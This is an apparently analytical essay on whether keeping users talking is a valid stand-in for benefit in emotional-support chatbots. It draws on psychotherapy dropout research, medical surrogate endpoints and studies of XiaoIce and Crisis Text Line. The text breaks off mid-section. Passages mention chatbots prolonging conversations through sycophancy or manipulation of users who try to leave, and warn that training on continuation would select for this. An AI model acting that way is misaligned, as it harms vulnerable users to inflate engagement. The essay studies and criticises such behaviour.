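# Is User Continuation a Valid Proxy for Benefit in Supportive AI?

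## What counts as continuation, benefit and a valid proxy

Supportive AI is conversational software that people use for emotional support. Some developers build it for mental health and others sell it as a companion, but many people confide in a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Hancock, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions*, therefore call companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, cite a nationally representative study in which 22.2% of young adults reported using AI tools for mental health advice.

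Benefit here means a lasting improvement in a person's condition or life. It is hard to measure because it shows up outside the conversation, often weeks later. Continuation means that a user keeps interacting with the AI, which the server records immediately. This makes continuation a tempting proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of another that is harder to observe.

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot late at night after a quarrel with her sister. She sends six messages, the chatbot answers the sixth with a question, and she never replies. The log is the same whether she felt calmer and went to bed, gave up because the answers were useless, or stopped because her sister called.

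Human services face the same gap. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) examines conversations on Crisis Text Line, a free American counselling service that works by text message. It classifies a conversation as disengaged, and therefore unsuccessful, if the counsellor's last message contains a phrase such as "stepped away from your phone" or a question that nobody answered. That is a defensible precaution for people in crisis. But the label records only that the person stopped replying, and they may have done so for an innocent reason, such as stepping away from the phone.

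### Four measures of continuation

Continuation can mean several different behaviours. The narrowest is sending another message after a particular reply. Conversation length is the number of messages or minutes from the first message to the last. Return is the number of later days on which the user comes back. Completion is whether the user finishes a planned programme, such as a course of six exercises. Three invented users of one app show how far these measures can diverge over a month.

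| User | System replies answered | Messages per conversation | Later days with a visit | Exercises finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, one long night | 79 of 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Ben, a short chat on each of 20 days | 60 of 80 | 4 | 19 | 0 of 6 |
| Chloe, one visit per exercise | 24 of 30 | 5 | 5 | 6 of 6 |

Ana and Ben sent the same number of messages. Ana ranks highest on conversation length but lowest on return, and Chloe, the only one to finish the programme, wrote the least. Conversation length rises with the share of replies a user answers, because a user who answers a share *p* of the system's replies sends an average of 1/(1 − *p*) messages per conversation. A developer can use whether the user sends a next message to compare two wordings of a single reply, whereas length describes the whole conversation.

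Measures of use also diverge in real logs. Van Swearingen and colleagues followed 1,284 users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, over four weeks. The median user was active on 19 days and sent 510 messages, but the mean was 1,121 messages because some users wrote far more than others. Active days, sessions and minutes each predicted slightly better day-to-day functioning at week four, after adjustment for users' functioning at the start. The estimates for number of messages pointed the same way but were not statistically significant. No measure accounted for more than 1.2% of the remaining variation in functioning, so the contrast is suggestive at most. Even so, whether a researcher reported a relation between use and functioning in these users would have depended on whether they had logged only days or only messages.

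Technology companies have long distinguished between how long people use a product and whether they come back to it. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft's search engine, Bing, splits its monthly query count into users, sessions per user and queries per session. The paper recommends raising sessions per user, because satisfied users come back more, and warns that a long session may indicate frustration. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) likewise says that the company does not judge success by time spent but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Treating return as a sign of satisfaction is reasonable for a search engine, since people always have something new to look up, but less so for an AI that supports people in distress, because someone whose trouble has passed may have no reason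 to come back.

Completion can only be measured if someone has first decided how much use is enough. *Assessing Patient Adherence to and Engagement With Digital Interventions for Depression* describes an earlier review, which held that a true measure of adherence needs the actual use, the intended use and a justification for the intended level. Only 8% of the studies in that review supplied all three. An open-ended companion has no intended level of use, so completion cannot be defined for its users.

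Leaving a study is also different from leaving the system. *Using Cluster Analysis to Explore Engagement and e-Attainment as Emergent Behavior* distinguishes the two, and cites a review of eleven real-world programmes in which 7% to 42% of those who signed up were still using the tool after four to six weeks, while 0.5% to 28.6% completed everything. Published retention figures often mix these events. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) studied Clare, a chatbot that people can text or telephone, and counted 21 of 348 active users, or 6%, as retained at eight weeks. Users counted as retained only if they kept interacting with Clare and also filled in the questionnaires. Some of the other 94% may have kept talking to Clare but stopped filling in the questionnaires.

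Psychotherapy researchers have not agreed on a definition of dropout either, even though endings are far easier to notice in therapy. Xiao, Castonguay and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing dropout*, applied three definitions to 2,977 student clients, and fewer than 1% met all three.

The usual umbrella term is engagement, which in its plain sense means how much, how often and how long a person uses a system, whatever the effect on them. Many clinical researchers want it to mean more than that. *Perspectives of Clinical Researchers on Engagement With Digital Mental Health Interventions* describes a concept that has cognitive, affective and behavioural parts, such as attention, emotion and use, but no standard definition. In *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health*, an international panel convened by Smith, Ward and colleagues (2025) also concluded that engagement requires use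 but involves more than use. This is reasonable, since a person can leave an app open and ignore it. But server logs don't record attention or motivation, so developers can only count engagement in the plain sense.

### Which benefit, and on what date

Benefit, like continuation, can be defined in several ways. It may refer to symptoms, such as scores on a depression or anxiety questionnaire, or to functioning, which Van Swearingen and colleagues assessed by asking about sleep, satisfaction with life and relationships, and the number of days in the past week on which the person had left home. Loneliness and reliance on the system are separate outcomes, and researchers measure reliance less often. In *Beyond Feeling Better*, Wang, Young and colleagues (2026) propose measuring reliance as the share of occasions on which a person took a difficult feeling to the system rather than managing it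 alone or turning to other people. A user's symptoms could improve while their reliance, measured this way, grew.

Whether a supportive AI appears to benefit its users can depend as much on when an outcome is measured as on which outcome is measured. Among the Clare users who answered at both the start and week four, distress fell a little and life satisfaction rose by 6.2 points on a scale from 5 to 35. Loneliness rose slightly, by about half a point on a scale from 3 to 9, with a margin of error that reached zero. For the 21 people who stayed to week eight, average loneliness rose from 5.8 at the start to 6.4 at week four, then fell to 5.4 at week eight. Someone who checked only loneliness at week four would have thought Clare mildly harmful, while someone who checked only life satisfaction would have thought it a success. Schäfer and colleagues had no control group and lost most of their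 users, so we can't reliably infer from either result what Clare caused.

Most studies of emotional dialogue end well before week four. Wang and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a single response, a conversation, use over time and the end of use. They coded the titles and abstracts of 91 papers and found none that evaluated users over time. The full texts might contain a few exceptions, and clinical studies like those of Ash and Clare follow people for weeks, but researchers usually question users at the end of the conversation.

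The questions in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) are typical of what researchers ask right after a conversation. Participants talked with an AI or a human partner for about a dozen exchanges, then immediately rated their satisfaction, enjoyment, positive and negative feelings, and desire to continue as separate items. These are reasonable questions, but the answers are themselves proxies for lasting benefit.

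Mood is a less obvious proxy because it directly measures how a person feels, but only at that moment. Relief at midnight may be gone by breakfast, and an honest talk about a bereavement may leave someone sadder that evening and steadier a month later. Wang and colleagues use the term "comfort trap" for the opposite pattern, in which conversations lift a user's mood while their own capacity to cope declines. Satisfaction is a judgement on the conversation, and a user may give a high rating to a system that flattered them or agreed with a poor plan. Both measures also lack data where it matters most, from users who leave before seeing the rating screen, such as the woman who fell silent after six messages. A study that checks continuation against satisfaction therefore compares one proxy with another, among the people who stayed.

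### Four meanings of "valid proxy"

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades because trials that wait for deaths or relapses are slow and expensive. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, define a surrogate endpoint, the clinical term for a proxy, as something that a trial measures in place of the patient's own wellbeing, functioning or survival. Their term for what people actually care about is the "target outcome". A surrogate is valid if it predicts a treatment's effect on the target outcome.

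Whether a proxy is valid depends on what it is used for. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the general rule for AI measurement that developers must demonstrate validity for the particular claim and use, and that good prediction alone does not establish it. For continuation in supportive AI, there are four claims to distinguish.

1. **Association.** Users who continue are better off, on average, than users who stop.
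2. **Cause.** Continuing makes a user better off than the same user would have been after stopping.
3. **Comparison.** Of two versions of a system, the one with more continuation helps its users more.
4. **Optimisation.** The comparison claim still holds after developers have trained the system to raise continuation.

These claims run from weak to strong, and each would support a different kind of decision. The association claim is enough for a rough forecast of which users are doing well. A company that sends reminders to lapsed users and says the reminders are for their good needs the causal claim. A company that tests two versions and ships the one with better retention needs the comparison claim, and one that uses continuation as a training reward needs the optimisation claim. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one, and medicine and web search provide clear examples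 of this inference failing at each step.

**From association to cause.** In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had survived a heart attack, 2,787 men received an inactive pill. Those who kept taking it survived more often than those who did not. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, put the gap in five-year survival at 10.9 percentage points before full adjustment. An inactive pill could hardly have caused that gap. Men who take their tablets faithfully differ from men who do not, in health and in many other ways, and most of the gap disappeared once Murray and Hernán adjusted for such differences. In their later analysis, the adjusted estimates ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 points, with wide margins of error. The adjustment required 39 facts about each man at the start of the trial and new health data every four months, far more than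 a chatbot company usually knows about its users.

The same mistake is possible with chatbots. In the Clare study, people who began with more distress and loneliness used the system less. Those who stayed were therefore less distressed and lonely before Clare could have had any effect, and comparing them with those who left would wrongly attribute the difference to Clare. Such a comparison can also hide a real benefit. If a system helps people and they leave once they have recovered, those who left will look healthy, and the association between continued use and better health will disappear or reverse even though continuing helped them.

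A bug in a Bing experiment showed users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who could not find what they wanted searched again and clicked on more advertisements. Making another query probably helped a user who faced bad results, but the version that led to more queries was still worse. The same pattern could occur with a supportive chatbot that takes twenty messages to make a useful remark.

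A system can also lengthen conversations in ways that have little to do with helping the user. It can flatter users, which is known as sycophancy, or manipulate them as they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), users who stayed after saying goodbye did so out of anger or curiosity, not enjoyment.

Cancer research shows how to quantify the comparison claim. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses treatment given before breast cancer surgery. Some patients have a "pathological complete response", meaning that no invasive cancer remains in the tissue samples taken at surgery. These patients later had relapses and similar events at 0.44 times the rate of other patients. Researchers also tested whether treatments that produce more complete responses prevent more relapses. Across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's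 effect on complete response accounted for almost none of the variation in its effect on relapse (R² = 0.03). That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 12 rather different trials, but even the top of its margin of error is 0.25.

A treatment can improve a proxy and still worsen the outcome the proxy stands for. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug raised the risk of cardiac death.

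The comparison claim does sometimes hold. For a different breast cancer treatment, given after surgery, Buyse and colleagues report that effects on disease-free survival predicted effects on overall survival well, with an R² of 0.85 across eight trials. Testing whether the claim holds for supportive AI would take a set of randomised comparisons between versions, each recording both continuation and a later outcome, and a log from one version cannot replace them, however many users it covers.

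**From comparison to optimisation.** Even if such comparisons showed that versions with more continuation had helped more, the result would apply only to the versions developers happened to build. Training on continuation produces new versions and selects them for whatever keeps people talking. Kohavi and colleagues remark that if short-term measures had matched Bing's long-term goals, Microsoft would have degraded its results on purpose. Engineers saw the absurdity and fixed the bug that had degraded search results, but an automated process that rewarded queries would have kept it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns more generally that models can improve measures such as speed or word counts without any gain in the human ability at stake.

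A proxy can become less reliable even when nobody is optimising for it. In advanced bowel cancer, the time before the disease worsened was once an excellent guide to a treatment's effect on survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to new treatments that patients could receive after the disease had worsened.

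### Four views of leaving and staying

Researchers hold four main views on how to interpret continuation. These views address different claims, and each can be right about some users. The oldest, from psychotherapy, is that leaving is a sign that help has failed, because clients who drop out early tend to do worse. The second is that leaving can be a sign of success, because people may stop once they have met their own goals, which Smith and colleagues call "e-attainment". The third is that staying may not indicate benefit, because it may reflect loneliness, habit, flattery or a design that makes it awkward to leave. The fourth is that continuation is informative only when researchers also know why the user stayed or left and how the user was doing afterwards.

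## Evidence that people who leave therapy early do worse

Psychotherapists usually regard a client's early departure as a warning, partly because therapy takes time. *Premature Discontinuation in Adult Psychotherapy* (Swift and Greenberg, 2012) cites research in which half of clients needed about 18 sessions to recover, and a review in which the median client stayed for only five or six. Clients who feel no better after four sessions, or who think the therapist has misunderstood them, also have less reason to return, so those who leave are unlikely to be a random selection. If they leave for these reasons, a missed appointment is evidence that therapy isn't helping, and it is available weeks before any final questionnaire.

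A developer could make the same argument for treating it as a bad sign when a user stops writing. Psychotherapy is one of the best fields for testing that argument because researchers have recorded both dropout and outcomes for decades.

### How many clients drop out

For years the standard figure for the dropout rate was 47%, the average Wierzbicki and Pekarik found across 125 studies in 1993. Swift and Greenberg averaged 669 later studies, with 83,834 clients, and got 19.7%. The rate could have fallen without clients becoming more committed to therapy, because short therapies with a fixed number of sessions had become common and Swift and Greenberg weighted the studies statistically, which the earlier review did not. Also, before dropout rates became a standard part of every trial report, many researchers may have mentioned them only when dropout was a problem. Swift and Greenberg's search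 supports this explanation. The studies they found by searching for words such as "dropout" averaged 28.1%, while those they found by checking reviews of treatment outcomes averaged 16.4%.

Dropout also varied with the setting, from 17.0% of clients in controlled trials to 26.0% in ordinary clinics. It was 17.8% in therapies limited to 20 sessions or fewer and 29.0% in therapies with no time limit. The school of therapy made almost no difference. Rates in individual studies ranged from 0% to 74%, so an average of "one in five" is a poor guide to the rate at any particular service. *Client predictors of therapy dropout in a primary care setting* cites an unpublished analysis in which dropout averaged 31% in England's public talking-therapy programme.

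Rates also depend on who counts as a dropout. Swift and Greenberg start from a definition most researchers would accept, that a client drops out if they start therapy but stop, without the therapist's agreement, before recovering from the problems that led them to seek help. Researchers use five methods to decide which clients meet that definition.

| Who counts as a dropout | Average rate | Whom the rule can misclassify |
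|---|---|---|
| A client who attends fewer than a set number of sessions | 18.3% | Someone who recovers quickly |
| A client who does not finish the planned course | 18.4% | Someone who recovers before the end |
| A client who misses an appointment and never returns | 24.4% | Someone who was content to stop but did not say so |
| A client who, in the therapist's judgement, left too soon | 37.6% | Anyone whom the therapist misread |
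| A client who leaves before reliably improving and reaching a normal score | 77% in one clinic | Someone satisfied with a smaller improvement |

The first four rates are Swift and Greenberg's averages. The last comes from a single training clinic. Xiao and colleagues cite that rate as a reason not to use the rule behind it, which counted three in four of the clinic's clients as dropouts.

These rates come from different studies, so differences between the studies could explain part of the spread. Xiao and colleagues avoided that problem by applying three definitions to the same student clients. They found that 15.3% missed their last scheduled session, and therapists classed 13.6% as dropouts. The third definition, deterioration, covered the 9.9% who ended therapy reliably worse on at least one of eight symptom scales and were not referred elsewhere. Altogether, 27.3% met at least one definition.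 The first two often overlapped, with 275 students meeting both.

Students who missed their last session were about as likely to have deteriorated as those who attended it. Of the 454 who missed it, 46 (10.1%) had deteriorated, compared with 9.9% of those who attended.

Xiao and colleagues found no relation between missing an appointment and deteriorating, which is evidence against treating a missed appointment as a warning. However, they included only students who had filled in a questionnaire within two weeks of their last appointment, and many who left abruptly may not have done so. Deterioration is also a strict measure, because it does not count students who merely failed to improve. Still, the result deserves some weight because the sample was large, with nearly 3,000 clients.

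Xiao and colleagues also found that differences between therapists and counselling centres, rather than between students, accounted for 16.7% of the variation in who missed the last session, compared with 6.5% of the variation in who deteriorated. They suggest that centres' rules may be responsible, such as closing a student's file after a certain number of missed sessions. A service can therefore change its dropout rate without changing how much it helps students.

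### How dropouts fare

*The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* reports that 60% of patients who completed therapy recovered, compared with 12% of those who dropped out. Completers also improved by six points more on average, which is more than their extra sessions would explain. Each additional session was associated with only half a point of improvement, so at that rate a dropout would have needed about twelve more sessions to make up the difference.

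The difference may also last. *A 10-year follow-up study of completers versus dropouts* traced people who had joined group therapy for eating disorders. After ten years, 30 of the 36 completers the researchers reached were doing well, compared with none of the 10 dropouts they reached. They could not find another 12 completers and 7 dropouts. Even if all the missing completers were doing badly and all the missing dropouts were doing well, completers would still be ahead, by 30 of 48 (63%) to 7 of 17 (41%), although with so few people that gap could easily be chance.

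Neither comparison establishes that leaving caused the worse outcome. In *Are psychotherapies with more dropouts less effective?*, Reich and Berman (2018) pooled studies that had measured distress in both dropouts and completers. The dropouts were more distressed when therapy ended, but they had also been more distressed when it began. The Coronary Drug Project's comparison of patients who took their pills regularly with those who didn't had the same flaw.

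Lack of benefit may also cause people to leave therapy early. A client who gets nothing from six sessions may reasonably stop. Her leaving is then a good indicator that the therapy failed, but persuading her to stay or reminding her to come back would only give her more of a therapy that was not working.

People who leave therapy early do not always do worse. Reich and Berman describe earlier studies in which dropouts had more symptoms or less relief than completers, but also studies that found no difference and some in which dropouts were doing well. Some clients leave because they have improved, and averaging their outcomes with those of dissatisfied clients hides the difference between the two groups.

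### Whether therapies that lose more clients are less effective

The comparison claim is that the version of a system that keeps more users also helps them more. The nearest equivalent in therapy to comparing two versions is a trial that compares two treatments. Reich and Berman collected such trials and tested whether the treatment with more dropout was also less effective. Because the outcomes of clients who dropped out were often unknown, they had to compare the outcomes of those who completed each treatment.

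That restriction can badly distort a comparison. For example, two therapies might each help 40 of 100 clients, with only unhelped clients dropping out. If 10 clients drop out of the first therapy, 40 of its 90 completers (44%) have improved. If 40 drop out of the second, 40 of its 60 completers (67%) have improved. The second therapy then looks much better, even though it drove more people away.

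Reich and Berman found the opposite pattern, in which treatments with more dropout were less effective even for the clients who completed them. If unhelped clients are the ones who leave, their missing data would make high-dropout treatments look more effective, so finding that these treatments were less effective is more persuasive. They add that dropout may be an especially bad sign in shorter treatments.

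*Are Psychotherapies with More Dropout Also Less Effective?* (Reich, 2015), a doctoral dissertation containing three analyses on the same questions, states in its abstract that more dropout predicted *greater* effectiveness for completers, the opposite of what the peer-reviewed article reports. The abstract may contain an error, or the result may have changed as Reich and Berman revised the work. The peer-reviewed article is the better guide, but the conflicting results mean that the finding needs independent replication before anyone builds on it.

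Depression research gives another reason for caution. *Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies of Depression in Adults with Two Meta-Analytical Approaches* reports that the odds of completing interpersonal therapy, which focuses on relationships, were 1.65 times the odds of completing the treatments it was compared with. For Aaron Beck's form of cognitive behavioural therapy, the odds were 0.77 times those of its comparison treatments. But 30 studies showed no difference in outcome between any types of treatment at follow-up. The studies could have missed small differences, but a health service that chose between these therapies by completion rate would have had no evidence that it was choosing the more helpful one.

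Differences between therapists fit the argument better. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* reports that therapists with above-average results kept more of their patients to the end and were considerably more effective with those who stayed. In Swift and Greenberg's data, the dropout rate was 26.6% in studies of trainees and 17.2% in studies of experienced therapists. Perhaps skilled therapists both help patients more and lose fewer of them, although they may also work in different clinics with different patients.

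On balance, therapy research gives the comparison claim some support, but it does not bear on the optimisation claim.

### The relationship between client and therapist

Much of the research on why clients leave concerns the therapeutic alliance. The psychologist Edward Bordin divided the alliance into a bond between client and therapist, agreement on the goals of therapy, and agreement on the tasks meant to achieve them. Researchers usually measure the alliance with a questionnaire on which clients rate statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other".

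Clients with a weaker alliance with their therapist are more likely to drop out. In *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010), Sharf, Primavera and Diener pooled 11 studies with 1,301 clients and found that the clients who stayed had alliance scores averaging 0.55 standard deviations higher than those who left (*d* = 0.55). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen client who stayed would have a stronger alliance than a randomly chosen dropout about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if alliance and dropout were unrelated.

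If one client in five drops out overall, a *d* of 0.55 implies that about 27% of clients in the weaker half of alliances will leave, roughly double the 13% in the stronger half. But about 73% of clients with weaker alliances stay, so a client's continued attendance is poor evidence that the relationship is going well.

The true relation between alliance and dropout may be smaller. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.18 across 27 samples, or a *d* of about 0.37. Most of those samples came from treatment for drug or alcohol problems, where people leave for many reasons unrelated to their therapist.

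Flückiger and colleagues mainly studied how the therapeutic alliance relates to client outcomes. Across 295 samples and more than 30,000 patients, they found a correlation of 0.278, so differences in alliance account for about 8% of the differences in outcome. The correlation was nearly identical for internet-based therapy, at 0.275 across 23 samples.

A poor alliance makes clients somewhat more likely both to leave and to fare worse, but this explains only a small part of the gap in outcomes between completers and dropouts. If dropout were related to outcome only through the alliance, the expected correlation between the two would be the product of the alliance's correlations with each, between 0.05 and 0.07. Either leaving early is bad for clients in some other way, or most of the gap has another source, such as how distressed clients were at the start.

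Studies cited by Flückiger and colleagues suggest that the alliance itself affects outcomes. They followed the same clients from session to session and found that a change in alliance preceded a change in symptoms. Because each client serves as their own comparison, this rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that agreeable people both like their therapists and recover easily.

There is also some evidence that the helper influences who leaves. Bowker, Saxon and Delgadillo (2025), in *First impressions matter*, studied 6,051 patients with depression or anxiety and the 148 therapists who had assessed them. After they adjusted for the patients' characteristics, part of the variation in later dropout depended on which therapist had assessed the patient. Patients who expected therapy to work were more likely to start it, but early expectations did not predict dropout among those who started.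 *The Feasibility of Using Guided Self-Help in Anorexia Nervosa* describes an online programme with human mentors. After one week, patients who later did not complete the final questionnaires agreed less with their mentors about the goals of the sessions than patients who did.

### How ruptures happen and how therapists repair them

An alliance rupture is a strain or breakdown in this relationship. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) applies the term even to minor tensions that client and therapist may barely notice. *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World* (Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag, 2022) distinguishes two forms, withdrawal and confrontation, which can occur together.

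A client may withdraw from the therapist or the work by falling silent, changing the subject, talking in abstractions, or going along with an exercise they think is pointless. Muran and colleagues interpret this as a way of protecting the relationship by setting aside their own wishes. A client may also confront the therapist by criticising them or trying to control the session, asserting themselves without regard for the effect on the relationship. Therapists also withdraw and confront.

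Ruptures are common. Safran and colleagues describe a study of three therapies in which 37% of patients and 56% of therapists reported at least one in the first six sessions. Patients may miss ruptures or prefer not to mention them. Another study covered 151 sessions with five patients. The patients reported ruptures in 42% of sessions, and trained observers found signs of them in 77%. The two sets of reports were not significantly related.

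Withdrawal is a particular problem when measuring continuation because the client still attends sessions. The equivalent in a chat might be a user who has stopped saying what she thinks but keeps sending short, polite replies, all of which would be logged as continuation.

Repair begins when the therapist or client acknowledges the strain, either openly or by a change in manner. The next step depends on the problem. A misunderstanding may take only a sentence or two to clear up, as when the therapist explains what they meant or recognises that the client's reaction makes sense.

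When the disagreement is about the work itself, the therapist and client renegotiate it. Muran and colleagues give the example of a client who has not filled in a thought record, a written log of her thoughts in difficult moments. When the therapist asks what got in the way, she admits that she does not see the point. They may then find another way for her to keep track of her thoughts, or the therapist may explain the purpose better and she may agree to try again.

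Deeper strains between therapist and client need to be explored. The therapist points out what is happening between them and invites the client to examine it. The client voices some mixed feelings and may become anxious and back away, in which case the therapist gently raises that too. If this goes well, a withdrawn client ends by saying plainly what she wants, and an angry client may get to the hurt behind his complaint.

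Safran and colleagues illustrate this with Liz, a 26-year-old with a history of depression and of relationships with domineering men. Her sessions seemed to go smoothly, but her therapist noticed that he kept asking concrete questions to keep them that way. He began to doubt that she was engaged, and told her so. Liz answered that he was the doctor and should lead. When he asked what that meant to her, she described a vast imbalance of power and her need to know what he wanted so that she would not disappoint him. In the next session, she brought up the same pattern in her relationships with men, and the alliance grew stronger. Liz had shown no sign of leaving, and her therapist found the problem by interrupting a conversation that seemed to be going well.

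### Whether repair helps

Patients whose therapists repair ruptures tend to do better. Safran and colleagues found only three comparable studies, with 148 patients, and calculated a correlation of 0.24 between repair and outcome. A later chapter, also called *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Eubanks, Muran and Safran, 2019), covered 11 studies with 1,314 patients and found a correlation of 0.29 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.47), or a *d* of 0.62.

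Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, found that ruptures were associated with worse outcomes (a correlation of −0.21), though in only four studies with 301 clients. They did not test whether repair changes this relation, and they warn that clients who are already doing badly may be more likely to have ruptures with their therapists.

Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018), a commentary on the work of Eubanks and her co-authors, points out that the link between repairing these tensions and recovery may not be causal either. Clients who are recovering may find it easier to make peace with their therapists.

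Teaching therapists to repair ruptures would be a better test, but the evidence for its benefit has weakened. The 2011 article reported a correlation of 0.65 for training, which reflected patients' change over the course of therapy, including any improvement that would have happened without the training. When the 2019 chapter compared therapists with and without the training, the correlation fell to 0.11 and was not statistically significant. With only six studies, a modest benefit remains possible.

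There is some experimental evidence that repairing ruptures helps keep clients in therapy. Safran and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers identified patients whose treatment seemed likely to fail and offered them a different one. They randomly assigned those who accepted to either a therapy focused on repairing ruptures or another standard treatment. Patients in the repair-focused therapy were significantly more likely to stay. In a separate study, failure to resolve early ruptures predicted dropout.

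If this account is even partly right, a good therapist will sometimes cause strain and then repair it, and a client's momentary wish to leave need not mean that the help is bad. The period over which developers measure continuation therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a chatbot asks the woman who quarrelled with her sister whether she might have said something hurtful herself, and she nearly closes the app. Taking her side would probably have made her more likely to send another message. If the chatbot then acknowledges that the question stung and explains why it asked, she may carry on and get something from the conversation. A developer who scores each reply by whether the user sends another message would penalise the question without crediting the repair. Whether she returns later in the week would be a fairer test, since therapy clients tend to leave over ruptures that stay unrepaired.

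### What an open-ended chatbot lacks

The therapy evidence depends on arrangements that most supportive AI does not have. A therapist and client agree on a goal, schedule appointments, and usually have some idea of when they will finish, so an ending is early relative to that agreement. Without it, most of the five definitions of dropout cannot be applied, since there is no appointment to miss and no therapist to judge whether the user left too soon. Only the symptom-based definition remains, and it requires users to fill in questionnaires before they leave.

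Leaving therapy is also a bigger step than leaving a chatbot conversation, because the client breaks an arrangement with another person and usually has to cancel a session or ignore a call to do it. Chatbot users close the window at the end of every conversation, whether or not it helped. Stopping after six messages is therefore much weaker evidence of failure than stopping therapy after six weekly sessions.

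The findings apply best to products that copy therapy's structure. If a user stops a six-exercise course after the second exercise, the developer can see that they left early and ask why. Even then, the therapy research supports treating the departure only as a reason to check on the user, because the course will not have helped some of those who leave, while others will have had enough help from two exercises.

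## Dialogue research that treats leaving as failure

Researchers who study supportive text conversations often have only the transcript, so several groups have taken a user's departure to mean that the help failed. The designers of early companion chatbots tried to make conversations longer, while later researchers have studied how conversations end or have simulated users who can leave.

### Conversation length as a goal

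Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) measures the success of such systems by "conversation-turns per session" (CPS), the average number of turns in one sitting. According to the paper, a customer-service system may need several turns to resolve a problem, but a social chatbot should reach ten or more because it exists to meet a need for affection and belonging. A social chatbot would therefore score poorly if its users felt better and left after four turns.

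Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that conversations with the first version averaged 5 turns and those with versions from 2016 onwards averaged 23. Conversations between people averaged 9 in their user study. They present the higher figure as a success, but the number of turns does not measure whether people got more from 23 turns with XiaoIce than from 9 with a friend.

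Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could raise its CPS without serving its users better. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, while a useful skill can shorten it by immediately giving people what they want. To correct for this, they averaged CPS over millions of active users for one to six months, reasoning that people do not return to a dull chatbot.

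That remedy is incomplete, because people who give up on a chatbot no longer count towards its average. Suppose half of all sessions last 5 turns and half last 41, for an average of 23. If everyone who has short sessions quits, the average rises to 41. Zhou and colleagues also tracked the number of active users, which would reveal such a loss, but they set out to maximise CPS.

XiaoIce's developers even included continuation in their definition of empathy. They trained its skill at commenting on users' photographs on comments with one of three ratings. The top rating was for empathetic comments likely to drive the conversation, and the bottom one was for comments likely to end it. Software assigned the upper two ratings by counting how often users had followed up on a comment. This method is reasonable for finding a good joke about a holiday photograph, but with a user in distress, it would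 treat a comforting remark that needed no answer as a failure.

The longest text conversation with XiaoIce that Zhou and colleagues found lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. They list it as a record, but they also describe a 30-minute limit on each session, which makes users take breaks for their health. They ask whether a user who isolates herself by talking only to XiaoIce should remain in control of the conversation. They therefore recognised that more conversation could harm someone, and responded by restricting extreme use while keeping longer conversations as the goal.

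*Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) still describes CPS, which was used for early versions of XiaoIce, as the system's main measure of long-term engagement. But the book also notes that information systems such as Bing use sessions per user as the long-term measure, which would make CPS a short-term one.

### Abandonment and closure

Conversation length also doesn't show whether a conversation ended with thanks or with silence. *Hanging in the Balance*, a study of Crisis Text Line by Vivian Nguyen, Lillian Lee and Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, centers on the difference between conversations that texters abandon, by ceasing to reply partway through, and conversations that reach closure, where texters stay until an ending.

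Counsellors follow a standard procedure when a texter goes quiet, so the researchers could identify abandoned conversations from the counsellor's last message alone. They counted a conversation as successful only if the texter finished it and then said in a survey that the counsellor had been helpful.

The researchers had access to more than 1.5 million conversations. For their main analysis, they paired each of 500 abandoned conversations with a different successful one of the same length. They also cut the last three turns from every conversation so that a goodbye could not reveal the outcome.

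Because of the pairing, the study compares abandonment with closure. It has no bearing on whether long conversations help more than short ones, so a developer could not cite it as a reason to reward longer chats.

The definitions also leave out everyone who finished the conversation but did not report being helped. Some of these texters will have rated the counsellor unhelpful, and others will have skipped the survey. The dissatisfied finishers matter most, because they would show how often conversations reach closure without benefit. Some people stay to the end out of politeness, much as a withdrawn therapy client goes along with an exercise she thinks is pointless. Comparing abandoned conversations only with those that earned a good rating may overstate how well a conversation's ending indicates its value.

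Texters who skip the survey may be a large group. Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) studied Open Up, a similar service for young people in Hong Kong, in *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*. Only 20.7% of its users answered the survey after a session, and 83.0% of those found the session helpful, so about one user in six gave a favourable answer.

### Finding the moments that matter

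*Hanging in the Balance* aimed to find "pivotal" moments, when the counsellor's next reply could most affect whether the texter stays. The idea comes from economics research on suspense. A chess game is suspenseful when the next move could greatly change who is likely to win.

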